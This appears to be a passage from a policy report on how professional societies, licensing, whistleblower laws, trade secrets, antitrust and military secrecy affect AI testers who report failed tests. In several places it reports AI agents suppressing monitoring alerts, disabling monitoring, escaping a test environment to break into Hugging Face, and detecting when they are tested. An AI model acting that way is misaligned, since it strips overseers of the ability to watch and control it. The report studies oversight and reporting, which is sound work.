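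In 2021 IEEE strengthened its discipline by extending the time limit for reporting breaches of professional ethics from two years to five and setting up a separate committee to review them, according to The Institute (2021). IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee* describes a body that advises the directors, recommends ethics courses and oversees disciplinary cases, with no role in supporting a member against an employer. The society's public work on ethics is mostly educational. The programme in *Announcing IEEE Ethics Week 2026*, published by Technology and Society, covers research conduct, teaching and the ethics of technologies such as AI.

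In 2026 an IEEE member still has a duty to report danger and may ask for help if they lose a job for doing so, but the society's recent record gives them no reason to count on getting it.

### What the codes require

The codes of IEEE, ACM and NSPE (the society for licensed American engineers) all require members to speak up about danger, but they differ in how much a member must do.

| Society | Duty when a member finds a danger | What the society does for that member |
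|---|---|---|
| NSPE | If overruled where life or property is at risk, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority | Publishes ethics opinions and has filed a court brief |
| IEEE | Promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public or the environment | May offer support if the directors choose |
| ACM | Report signs of risks that might cause harm, and consider whistleblowing if leaders do not act | Publishes guidance on its code |

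NSPE gives its members the clearest duty to disclose. In Scientific American's *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader credits the society with telling engineers decades ago to go to outside authorities when they get no redress at work. NSPE's code also lets engineers reveal an employer's information without consent when the law or the code requires it. IEEE's code doesn't specify whom to tell, so a member could satisfy it by telling only a manager.

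ACM's 2018 code comes closest to addressing an AI tester's problems. It calls for extraordinary care in identifying the risks of machine learning systems, and advises against deploying a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict, unless its owners keep reassessing them. Its guidance on whistleblowing is more cautious. Members should first assess the situation carefully, since misguided reports can do harm. This is sensible advice, but a nervous employee could use it as a reason to wait indefinitely.

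A member who invokes one of these duties usually receives an opinion from the society or no response. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review discusses cases with the names removed. It does not investigate who is telling the truth, and no employer has to follow its conclusions. In a 1965 case, it decided that engineers who believed a product was unsafe were justified in refusing to work on it, and recognised that they would probably lose their jobs for refusing. ACM has a procedure for complaints against members but no real counterpart to IEEE's ethical support.

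NSPE did go further for David Monts, a licensed electrical engineer at the University of New Orleans. Monts objected when managers cut costs by leaving fire alarms and emergency exit lights out of renovation plans, and he took the matter to the university's lawyers. In July 1996, shortly before he was due to speak to them again, the university dismissed him for having a negative attitude and disrupting meetings. *Judges Versus Engineers* (Unger, 2003) tells the story from Monts's side. Two engineers who had worked with him denied that he was disruptive. The supervisor who had signed the dismissal letter later described Monts as among the most competent people he had worked with and claimed that superiors had ordered the firing. But the supervisor would not sign a sworn statement, fearing the university might damage his reputation, so the judge disregarded his account.

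Monts argued that the law required him, as a licensed engineer, to speak out about danger. The judge dismissed his case without a trial, partly because Louisiana had no general rule against firing someone for acting in the public interest. An appeals court added that his complaints were not protected speech because he had raised them only within his department and with the university's lawyers. Yet engineers are usually advised to try every internal route before going outside.

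The Louisiana Engineering Society, an NSPE affiliate, gave Monts $100. NSPE filed what Unger considered an excellent brief asking the state's supreme court to hear the case, but the court refused. Monts had spent more than $140,000 on legal costs, and the university wanted about $5,000 more from him. Unger noted bitterly that IEEE had helped the BART engineers while NSPE did almost nothing for them, and that the two societies had now reversed roles.

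### The power of a licence

Two engineers lost their licences over the collapse of two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The walkways fell into the crowded lobby on 17 July 1981 and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long steel rods. A change during construction replaced each rod with two shorter ones, so the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's joints. Federal investigators found that even the original joints would have held only about 60 percent of the load the city's building code required.

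Missouri's licensing board brought a case against Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, his project engineer. Neither had checked the joint properly. A state hearing officer found both guilty of gross negligence in 1985, and the board revoked their licences. The engineers appealed and lost in 1988. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges, so the revocation was the most serious personal penalty either of them faced. It did not stop them from practising in states where they kept a licence.

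A licence also gives an engineer some power over an employer. The law requires a licensed engineer's seal on the plans for most large buildings. An engineer who thinks a design is unsafe can refuse to seal it, and the client must then find another engineer, who has the same duty and would risk the same penalty. An AI company, by contrast, can release a model even if a tester refuses to sign the safety report.

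The threat of losing a licence can discourage candour too. An engineer who finds their own mistake before anyone is hurt has good reason to fix it and tell nobody. Pilots have a similar incentive, so the FAA waives some penalties for those who report their errors. Gillum lectured to engineers about the Hyatt collapse only after the authorities had established what he did wrong and punished him for it.

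Licensing laws can also restrict outsiders. In Oregon, Mats Järlström worked out that yellow traffic lights did not give cars enough time to turn right, and he sent his analysis to officials and the press. The state's engineering board fined him $500 for practising engineering without a licence. In 2018 a federal court found that Oregon had violated his right to free speech. A licensing law for AI testers would need to avoid silencing people outside the profession who find faults in models.

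### Why software engineers stayed unlicensed

Most American engineers never face a licensing board, since by a common estimate only about one in five has a licence, largely because of the industry exemption in state laws. Defenders of the exemption argue that companies are liable for their products whoever designed them, and that an engineer in a factory does not sell services directly to the public. NSPE replies that the public deserves the same protection from an unsafe product as from an unsafe bridge. Both arguments have some force, though NSPE's members, as licensed engineers, would benefit if the law required more engineers to hold a licence.

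Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and other states considered doing the same. David Parnas, a pioneer of software design, supported licensing because the public had no other way to tell who was competent to write software on which lives depended. ACM disagreed and withdrew from its joint work with IEEE's Computer Society on defining the profession. In 2000 it concluded that knowledge of software engineering was too immature for a licence to guarantee anything, so licensing would give people false confidence. It also thought a system developed for civil engineers did not suit how programmers worked. Critics added that candidates would first have to pass a general engineering exam on subjects few programmers had studied, such as thermodynamics.

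The supporters got their exam in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, in a country with over a million software developers. The national council that ran the exam held the last one in April 2019.

ACM's opposition and the unsuitable general exam probably put some candidates off. But the industry exemption is the better explanation, because almost no software job required the licence and a company could ship a program without anyone's seal. Civil engineers study for their exams, whether or not they believe in licensing, because they can't take charge of a public building without passing.

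The obstacles that stopped software licensing also apply to AI testing. Nobody agrees on what a competent tester must know, the methods change every few months, and employers do not need licensed staff. If a state created a licence for AI testers, it might attract fewer candidates than the 81 who took the software engineering licensing exam before it was discontinued.

### Leverage without a licence

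IEEE can expel a member only by a two-thirds vote of a hearing board and then of the directors, and the expelled person can still do the same job. The penalty would matter more if employers or conferences took membership seriously.

A society can do somewhat more for a member who has behaved well. The early, quiet inquiry that Unger proposed needs no licence and little money, only volunteers whom a lab would take seriously. If that failed, the society could investigate and publish its findings. Frontier labs compete hard for a small number of researchers, so a finding that a lab had punished a tester for an honest report might hurt its recruitment. Publication would also help the tester find another job, which the BART engineers struggled to do.

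A code could also help in court if a society writes it before the dispute starts. IEEE's lawyers had to argue from a general duty to protect the public. An AI tester would have a stronger case under a specific rule, such as one requiring testers to report any escape from a test environment, because the lab would struggle to claim that the tester had invented the duty. The rule would not override a confidentiality contract, and whistleblower laws would probably protect the tester better where they apply. Where they don't, engineers may lose their jobs even if the law requires them to speak, as Monts discovered in Louisiana.

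Money is the easiest thing for a large society to provide. Monts's entire legal bill, split among IEEE's 400,000 members, would have come to about 35 cents each. A new society of 2,000 AI testers would need $70 from each member to cover one such case. If it took the money from frontier labs instead, it would depend on the companies its members might need to challenge.

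## Employer pressure: contracts, lawsuits and competition law

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and program manager Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of a pattern of breaking its rules on handling information but gave no details. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting and never acted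 on her request to remove it.

OpenAI had reportedly checked the personal phones of the three safety researchers it fired and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

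Outsiders can't tell who is right. A lab needs rules about sensitive information, since a careless employee could reveal how to get around its security. But OpenAI's staff saw colleagues lose their jobs for reasons the company would not specify, and the three wrote that people there were now "afraid to speak". Employees who don't know what they're allowed to say will probably keep quiet about things the company would have let them discuss.

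### What an employee signs and stands to lose

A lab's confidentiality agreement typically covers anything an employee learns at work that the lab has not published. It therefore covers unpublished test failures, whether the details are dangerous, commercially valuable or merely embarrassing. The lab rarely has to sue over a breach because it can usually dismiss the employee instead.

A non-disparagement clause goes further and forbids criticism even when every fact in it is public. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the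 company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. OpenAI dropped the clause that year and released most former employees from their promises.

A few weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked labs to let staff raise risks anonymously with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation that had relevant expertise. A professional society could be that organisation.

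As of 2026, California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making any rule or contract that stops certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. Developers must tell those employees about their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. OpenAI also has a policy on raising concerns, first published in October 2024, and a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Employees can use these routes to reach managers, directors and government officials, but they still need the company's permission to discuss a failed test with an outside expert. If Korbak's account is accurate, that permission gives them little protection against a later complaint about how they discussed it.

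Trade secret law applies even to people who never signed a contract. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Labs interpret this definition broadly. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes a suit in which Elon Musk's AI company argues that even the contents of its training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Courts have sometimes treated knowledge of what does not work as a trade secret, so an account of a failed test could qualify. Someone who receives a trade secret, knowing that the source had a duty to keep it, can also be liable, so a society's officers could become defendants alongside the member who confided in them.

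The federal trade secrets statute protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A society could use this exception by paying independent lawyers to hear members' accounts before any of the society's volunteers learn the details.

Unvested shares put pressure on employees even without a special contract clause. Labs pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest over time, and employees who leave or lose their jobs forfeit the unvested ones. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees had to stay six months before any shares vested, and that he left after four. Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which made his warning more credible,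 although he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Few colleagues with a mortgage and several years of unvested shares would find it as easy to leave.

A tester's next job is harder to protect by law. California voids most clauses that would bar a former tester from joining a rival lab, but a lab can still damage the tester's reputation. OpenAI publicly accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust", and future employers are likely to see that before calling for a reference. Outside evaluators also depend on labs, which can decline to renew their contracts or reduce their access. The three researchers worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify doing this to METR.

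### Whom the law lets an employee tell

Whistleblower laws override some of these pressures, but only for certain people making certain disclosures to certain recipients.

| Law and status in late 2026 | Who has protection | For which disclosures | To which recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; all employees for breaches of law | Dangers from catastrophic risk; breaches of law | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues who can investigate; for breaches of law, any government agency |
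| New York's general whistleblower law, which also covers breaches of the RAISE Act once its duties begin in January 2027 | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Suspected breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies, usually after an attempt to tell the employer |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants and some others | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, the authorities and, under strict conditions, the public |
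| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law; substantial dangers from AI; security lapses that could allow theft of AI technology | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress and managers |

None of these laws protects an engineer for telling a professional society.

SB 53 lists who can receive protected disclosures, and the statute as published by FindLaw includes no outside experts. The public isn't on the list either, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the law as protecting employees who "warn the public". LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the phrase "federal authority" includes even members of Congress. On the same reading, talking to METR would not count as a protected disclosure,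 whatever OpenAI's real reason for dismissing Korbak. He might still have a claim if he had raised the same danger with a manager and could link his dismissal to that.

SB 53 also sets a high threshold for danger. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* limits catastrophic risk to a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Testers are badly placed to estimate this. If an agent escapes from a test and reads files on a stranger's server, the actual damage may be close to nothing, and whether the next escape could cost a billion dollars is a matter of opinion. However, the law requires only "reasonable cause to believe", so an employee who turns out to be wrong can keep the protection.

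A breach of the law is a more practical ground for a report because all employees can use it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. An employee who discovers that the company skipped a test it had committed to in its framework can report this to the attorney general without estimating casualties.

Once a case reaches court, SB 53 helps the employee considerably, with rules that David Monts did not have in Louisiana. The employee has to show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. A successful employee can recover legal fees, and a judge deciding whether to order temporary relief must consider the effect on colleagues who might otherwise stay silent.

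The official penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, or 0.002 percent of the $500 million in yearly revenue above which a company counts as a large developer. LawAI reasonably expects damages in an employee's own lawsuit to deter companies more. It also notes that companies could probably identify who sent a report through the anonymous internal channel, especially if few people are allowed to use it, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try.

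SB 53 still leaves a gap for testers at outside firms, although early drafts went further than the final text. According to San Francisco Public Press, legislators also removed a reference to third-party audits and cut the fine for the worst incidents from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's general labour law gives broader protection, since it covers many contractors and a danger does not have to threaten 50 people. The RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53, adds duties for developers, and an employee could report a developer that breaks them. Legislators left separate whistleblower provisions out of the act.

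The EU comes closest to protecting a disclosure outside government. Its rules allow someone to go public if the authorities have failed to act in time after a report, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or have no effect. Telling a closed meeting of engineers would hardly count as going public, so a European tester could have less legal protection for that than for a newspaper interview. The rules also offer little protection to someone employed in San Francisco, even if the lab sells its models in Europe.

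Within these limits, a society could still help members by telling them, before they disclose anything, which recipients the law covers and in what order to approach them. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the law gives employees a heavy moral responsibility to report risks, and nervous employees need advice to carry it out. Lawmakers could also add qualified professional societies to the list of recipients. They would have to specify which societies qualify and how those societies must protect what they hear. Otherwise, a rival lab could set one up to collect secrets.

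### Why company lawyers resist written accounts

Company lawyers' main objection to candour, which McGregor described, is that a plaintiff can obtain a frank account of a failure. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its staff under oath. State attorneys general can issue subpoenas before they sue.

The rules of evidence usually stop plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof that a company was negligent, because otherwise companies might put off repairs. A written analysis of the fault has no such general protection. Companies can bring some analysis under attorney-client privilege by having lawyers direct the investigation. But they usually lose the privilege if they share the analysis with a rival or a professional society, so protecting the analysis this way usually means that nobody outside the company learns from the failure.

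When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used the company's own publications against it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions two of them. In October, OpenAI had reported that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both publications were useful warnings to other labs, and both now appear in a complaint that asks a judge to make OpenAI give up profits from allegedly risky practices.

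Yet Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. His complaint alleges that company officials told his office they had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, then refused to give details of all the incidents they knew about. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state as saying that OpenAI's response to subpoenas included "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with the attorney general. It also complains that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

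That complaint deserves some sympathy, since a lab that had published less would have given the state less to quote. But OpenAI would have been in trouble even if it had published nothing. Hugging Face knew about the break-in, and *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, shows that officials in several states were asking questions. The central accusation concerns conduct, namely that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. No court has yet decided whether that is true.

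The direct financial penalty may be modest. California is asking for $2,500 per violation, so 80 violations would cost $200,000. The penalty could be much larger if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more than either penalty.

Internal safety warnings can also become evidence against a company. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports an earlier suit, over the risks of ChatGPT, in which Florida's attorney general accused the company of suppressing such warnings. The state would need the warnings to prove that. A company that ignored a written warning is in a worse position than one that ignored a spoken one. Lawyers can respond by urging managers to act on warnings or by urging engineers not to write them down.

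### The privilege for hospital safety reports

American hospitals had the same problem, and Congress partly solved it with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can prepare an analysis of a medical error and send it to a patient safety organisation, a body that meets federal requirements. The organisation collects these analyses from many hospitals, studies them together and advises the hospitals. With narrow exceptions, a plaintiff can't obtain the analysis or use it in court. The hospital may not punish an employee for reporting to such an organisation in good faith.

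The privilege covers the analysis but not the underlying facts. An injured patient can still get the medical record, question the surgeon and sue. A hospital also cannot use the privilege to hide records it must keep for other purposes, although courts have disagreed about where that limit lies. In 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled that a hospital had to give a family reports of adverse incidents, because the state's constitution gave patients a right to them.

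Participation is voluntary, but the federal health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. This is an encouraging sign that people will report, though the hospitals' opinions don't show that fewer patients are harmed.

A similar law for AI would fill the two largest gaps in a tester's protection by making a professional body a lawful recipient of reports and preventing plaintiffs from obtaining the tester's analysis. It would largely resolve McGregor's worry for reports submitted through the required channel.

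A privilege for AI labs could also do harm. Hospitals must keep a medical record for each patient, but the owner of a server that an AI agent has broken into may have no evidence except traffic from an unfamiliar address, while the lab holds the logs and transcripts. If the lab could label those as safety analysis, the victim might never learn what happened. The privilege should therefore cover only the explanation of a failure, and require labs to preserve the logs and give them to regulators and injured parties. Hospitals also answer to licensing authorities and government inspectors, who can investigate errors without the privileged reports, whereas Congress would be giving labs the protection without most of that supervision.

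### What competing labs may tell each other

Competition law gives lawyers another reason for caution when people from several labs meet. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing information with a competitor is not illegal in itself, but courts look at what the companies share and how it is likely to affect competition. Discussing future prices, salaries or release dates is legally risky because rivals who know them can avoid competing.

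A technical account of how an agent escaped from a test is much safer to share. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break competition law, since such information is technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. Much the same is true of a description of a faulty network setting. A society could reduce the remaining risk by limiting discussion to past failures, publishing an agenda and having a lawyer present to stop any talk of future products.

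Agreeing on how to respond to a failure is riskier. If five labs hear the same alarming talk and promise one another not to release a certain kind of model for six months, they have agreed to limit what they sell, and a good motive may not be a defence. NSPE's code of ethics once forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap, unsafe structures. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Labs that agreed to slow down because competing on speed was unsafe would face the same objection. A society may still write genuine safety standards, provided it avoids the kind of abuse that made ASME liable in the Hydrolevel case.

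On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that labs could hold safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

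The subscribers will need to show more than similar speeches, because American courts require evidence that competitors agreed. Companies are also generally free to ask the government to change the law, even if the change would reduce competition. But a weak case can still be expensive, and if it survives the early stages, the plaintiffs could demand messages between employees of different labs. A cautious lawyer may tell a tester to skip a workshop for that reason alone, even if the whole programme is lawful.

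In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust specialists who answered the business group's question opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance should be enough for sharing accounts of failed tests, since most of this sharing is already lawful and people just lack confidence that it is. But labs that want to bind one another to a joint pause would probably need a statute, or a regulator that imposed the same limit on all of them.

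### Resigning and speaking from inside

Some employees avoid at least part of this pressure by resigning before they speak out. Coxon wrote in his resignation post, which drew more than 115 million views, that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan.

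The exchange was frank but contained little that a tester could use. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners in future. His example of models that can detect when someone is testing them was already familiar in the field. Hubinger conceded the main point while still working at Anthropic, so at least one senior lab employee could voice alarm about AI in general. OpenAI's three researchers lost their jobs in a dispute over much more specific information.

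David Robinson, who left OpenAI soon afterwards, knew a great deal about its tests. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years there and led the safety reports for 12 launches. His essay in The Atlantic called for the kind of rigour that nuclear plants require. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to releasing products and improving their safeguards as problems appear, which he said "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The failure Robinson pointed to, the Hugging Face break-in, was already public.

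Former employees still owe their old employer confidentiality, which helps explain why resignation essays discuss company culture and forecasts rather than specific test results. A resignation can draw a lot of attention to a general danger, but it is a poor way to tell other testers which setting to check. The person who resigns also stops seeing new test results, so their knowledge goes out of date within months.

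Two OpenAI employees had given a much more specific warning internally. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, they told executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The replay was an easier test than a live one because the monitors' designers knew what had happened, but the result suggests that the two employees had identified a fault worth fixing.

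The employees' warning came early and went to people with the power to act, but it still failed. SB 53 would have protected a further report to the attorney general if the employees reasonably believed that the poor monitoring broke the law, for example by departing from OpenAI's published framework. An early, quiet inquiry from a respected society, as Unger proposed, might have made executives reconsider. But the employees could not have briefed the society without risking their jobs, and IEEE, having withdrawn from employment disputes, would have been unlikely to inquire.

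On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Departures can deprive a lab of scarce expertise and make it harder for the company to cite its safety team as proof of good intentions. They also remove the people most likely to read the logs and object. A researcher who stays probably changes little if they are one of hundreds, but may change a lot if they are the last person on a team who understands how its monitoring works.

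A society could use both people who stay at the labs and people who leave. Members inside the labs would know about current failures. Former employees could sit on a review panel or chair an ethics committee without asking a manager, and could criticise a lab by name. They would still need to keep their old employers' secrets, and to stand aside when a report concerned a test they had worked on.

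## Military secrecy, export controls and the retracted drone story of 2023

An engineer who describes a failed test may face prosecution by a government as well as dismissal by an employer. Military rules also restrict who can hear about a failure, so a tester with permission to discuss one may first have to check the listeners' citizenship.

### What stops a military tester from speaking

American officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if they can reasonably expect its release to damage national security, according to the IT Law Wiki's summary of the executive order that President Obama signed in December 2009. Failed tests easily meet this standard because they can reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, such as a drone getting lost whenever someone jams its satellite signal. Successful demonstrations reveal less, and press releases often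 announce them.

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010) forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions* contains a similar ban for nuclear information. Such bans are hard to enforce because a weapon's weakness is usually both embarrassing and useful to an enemy. The order also requires officials who classify information to take yearly training, which covers how to avoid classifying too much. It allows sanctions for classifying information improperly as well as for failing to protect it. In practice, officials will probably face no consequences for classifying a harmless report, but may lose their careers for disclosing a secret.

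To read a classified report, a person needs both a security clearance and a need to know, meaning a government task that requires that particular information. This limits the damage one spy can do, but it also separates engineers who could help each other. Suppose two teams are testing different drones that use the same navigation software, and one team finds that the software fails over water. Someone in the first team's programme has to realise that the second team needs the finding, but may not know that the second drone exists.

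Much of what military testers know is unclassified but still subject to export control. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover technical data about weapons, and the Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology, including some with military uses. Under both, sharing such information with a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the United States. IEEE (2019) warned its members that an email could break the export rules and that violations could lead to large fines or prison. An account of why a guidance system failed is likely to contain controlled data, since it usually has to explain how the system should have worked.

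Military staff must also submit their talks for review before presenting them at a society's meeting. The Department of Defense's *Presentation of DoD-Related Scientific and Technical Papers at Meetings* (2016) sets out the procedure. Authors submit the text or an abstract before giving it to the organisers, and clearance for an abstract does not cover the full paper. They must describe the meeting and who can attend, because a talk too sensitive for a public meeting may be acceptable at a closed one. Reviewers can clear the talk, ask for changes or refuse, and must explain how to appeal. Contractors need a review only if their contract requires one, and unclassified fundamental research is mostly exempt.

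This procedure is less restrictive than its reputation suggests. The department encourages its engineers to give talks and tells them to aim for the widest audience that security allows. But a tester who wants to describe a failure is asking officials to approve something that may embarrass their own department, usually with a conference deadline approaching. A slow review will stop the talk just as a refusal would.

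The Department of Defense's *Directive-type Memorandum 24-005* (2024) deals with the review of works that current and former personnel write privately. A tester who retires to speak freely may therefore still need to submit a manuscript for review.

Officials who review talks examine the slides, but they see the speaker's notes only if the speaker provides them. They cannot review an anecdote that the speaker improvises on stage.

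### Restricted sessions

Engineering societies work within these rules by holding restricted sessions open only to people with a given nationality, clearance or need to know. AIAA, the American aerospace society, has held sessions on export-controlled work within its ordinary conferences. AIAA's *ITAR Information* lists what people must bring to a special registration desk, beginning with proof of US citizenship. Company employees also need a copy of a government certificate that allows their firm to receive controlled data. The certificate takes at least four to six weeks to obtain and covers only one of the firm's offices.

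Security is tighter at the society's DEFENSE Forum. The DSIAC's listing, *AIAA’s 2024 Defense Forum* (2024), describes it as a Secret/NOFORN event, so even cleared foreigners from allied countries can't attend. AIAA's *General FAQs* bans fitness trackers and magazines from the session rooms and requires hearing aids to be in airplane mode.

The Military Operations Research Society (MORS) is for people who use mathematics and simulation to study military decisions. It grew out of classified symposia that the US Navy began sponsoring in 1957, and it also publishes an unclassified journal.

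| Meeting | Who may attend | What can leave the room |
|---|---|---|
| AIAA's open sessions | Anyone who registers | The published paper |
| AIAA's export-controlled sessions | US citizens who work for the government or a certified contractor | A public abstract and attendees' own notes, which they must protect |
| AIAA's DEFENSE Forum | US citizens with a verified Secret clearance | No notes |
| MORS's classified symposia | Traditionally, people with a Secret clearance and a need to know | Talks that the author's organisation has separately cleared for release |

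Even if a society's programme committee finds a talk interesting enough to accept, the agency that controls the information decides who may hear it. AIAA makes American speakers responsible for leaving export-controlled data out of talks in open sessions. In its *ITAR Compliance* policy, the IEEE Aerospace Conference likewise expects authors to obtain any clearances themselves.

Very little from a restricted session reaches the open literature. AIAA requires a public abstract for each export-controlled paper but does not distribute the paper afterwards. For its 2007 symposium, MORS put a presentation on the conference disc only if it was unclassified, approved for public release and exempt from export licensing. The Pentagon asks for copies of papers it has sponsored for its technical library. An engineer with the right access might find an account of a failure there years later, but only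 if they knew to look for it.

Other meetings restrict access in tiers. The Institute of Navigation's *JNC Attendance and Clearance Requirements* describes three days of US-only sessions at a convention centre, followed by a day at an air force base for sessions classified Secret. AI has closed meetings too. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Required Security Clearance Form* (2026) is for a conference on AI for national security. The conference is classified overall as Top Secret/SCI, a level that covers some of the government's most closely held intelligence. Some of its speakers may well describe AI systems that failed, but hardly anyone who tests models at a civilian lab would hear them.

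Speakers can safely be more specific in restricted sessions than under the flight testers' disclosure agreement, because a listener who repeats what they say may be committing a crime. Outsiders cannot tell how often speakers use this freedom to describe their mistakes rather than their successes.

Restricted sessions admit people by nationality and clearance, so they may exclude the person who most needs the lesson. AIAA's export-controlled sessions are stricter than the law requires. The Pentagon's rules allow certified Canadians to receive such data, but AIAA admits only US citizens and tells permanent residents to write in for specific requirements. A similar session for AI testers would exclude everyone at the UK's AI Security Institute who isn't American. It would also exclude some members of teams at frontier labs, where many researchers are foreign nationals.

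The Pentagon promises not to interfere in how societies plan their meetings. If a society can't or won't control access, the Pentagon may hold its own closed meeting on the same topic nearby, so the society doesn't have to check passports itself.

### IEEE and the Huawei reviewers

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. IEEE, a New York corporation with members in about 160 countries, then had to work out whether a journal editor who sent an unpublished paper to a reviewer at Huawei was exporting technology.

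IEEE decided not to take the risk, and its guidance of 22 May restricted what people from the listed companies could do. They could remain members, attend open conferences and submit papers, but they could not take part in private technical discussions or see other people's manuscripts before IEEE had accepted them. They could review a paper after its acceptance, when a review would serve little purpose. They also could not order an IEEE coffee mug from the United States. KrASIA's *IEEE ignites backlash after barring Huawei-related scientists from peer review* reports that IEEE told editors at about 200 journals they might face "severe legal implications" if they continued to work with such reviewers.

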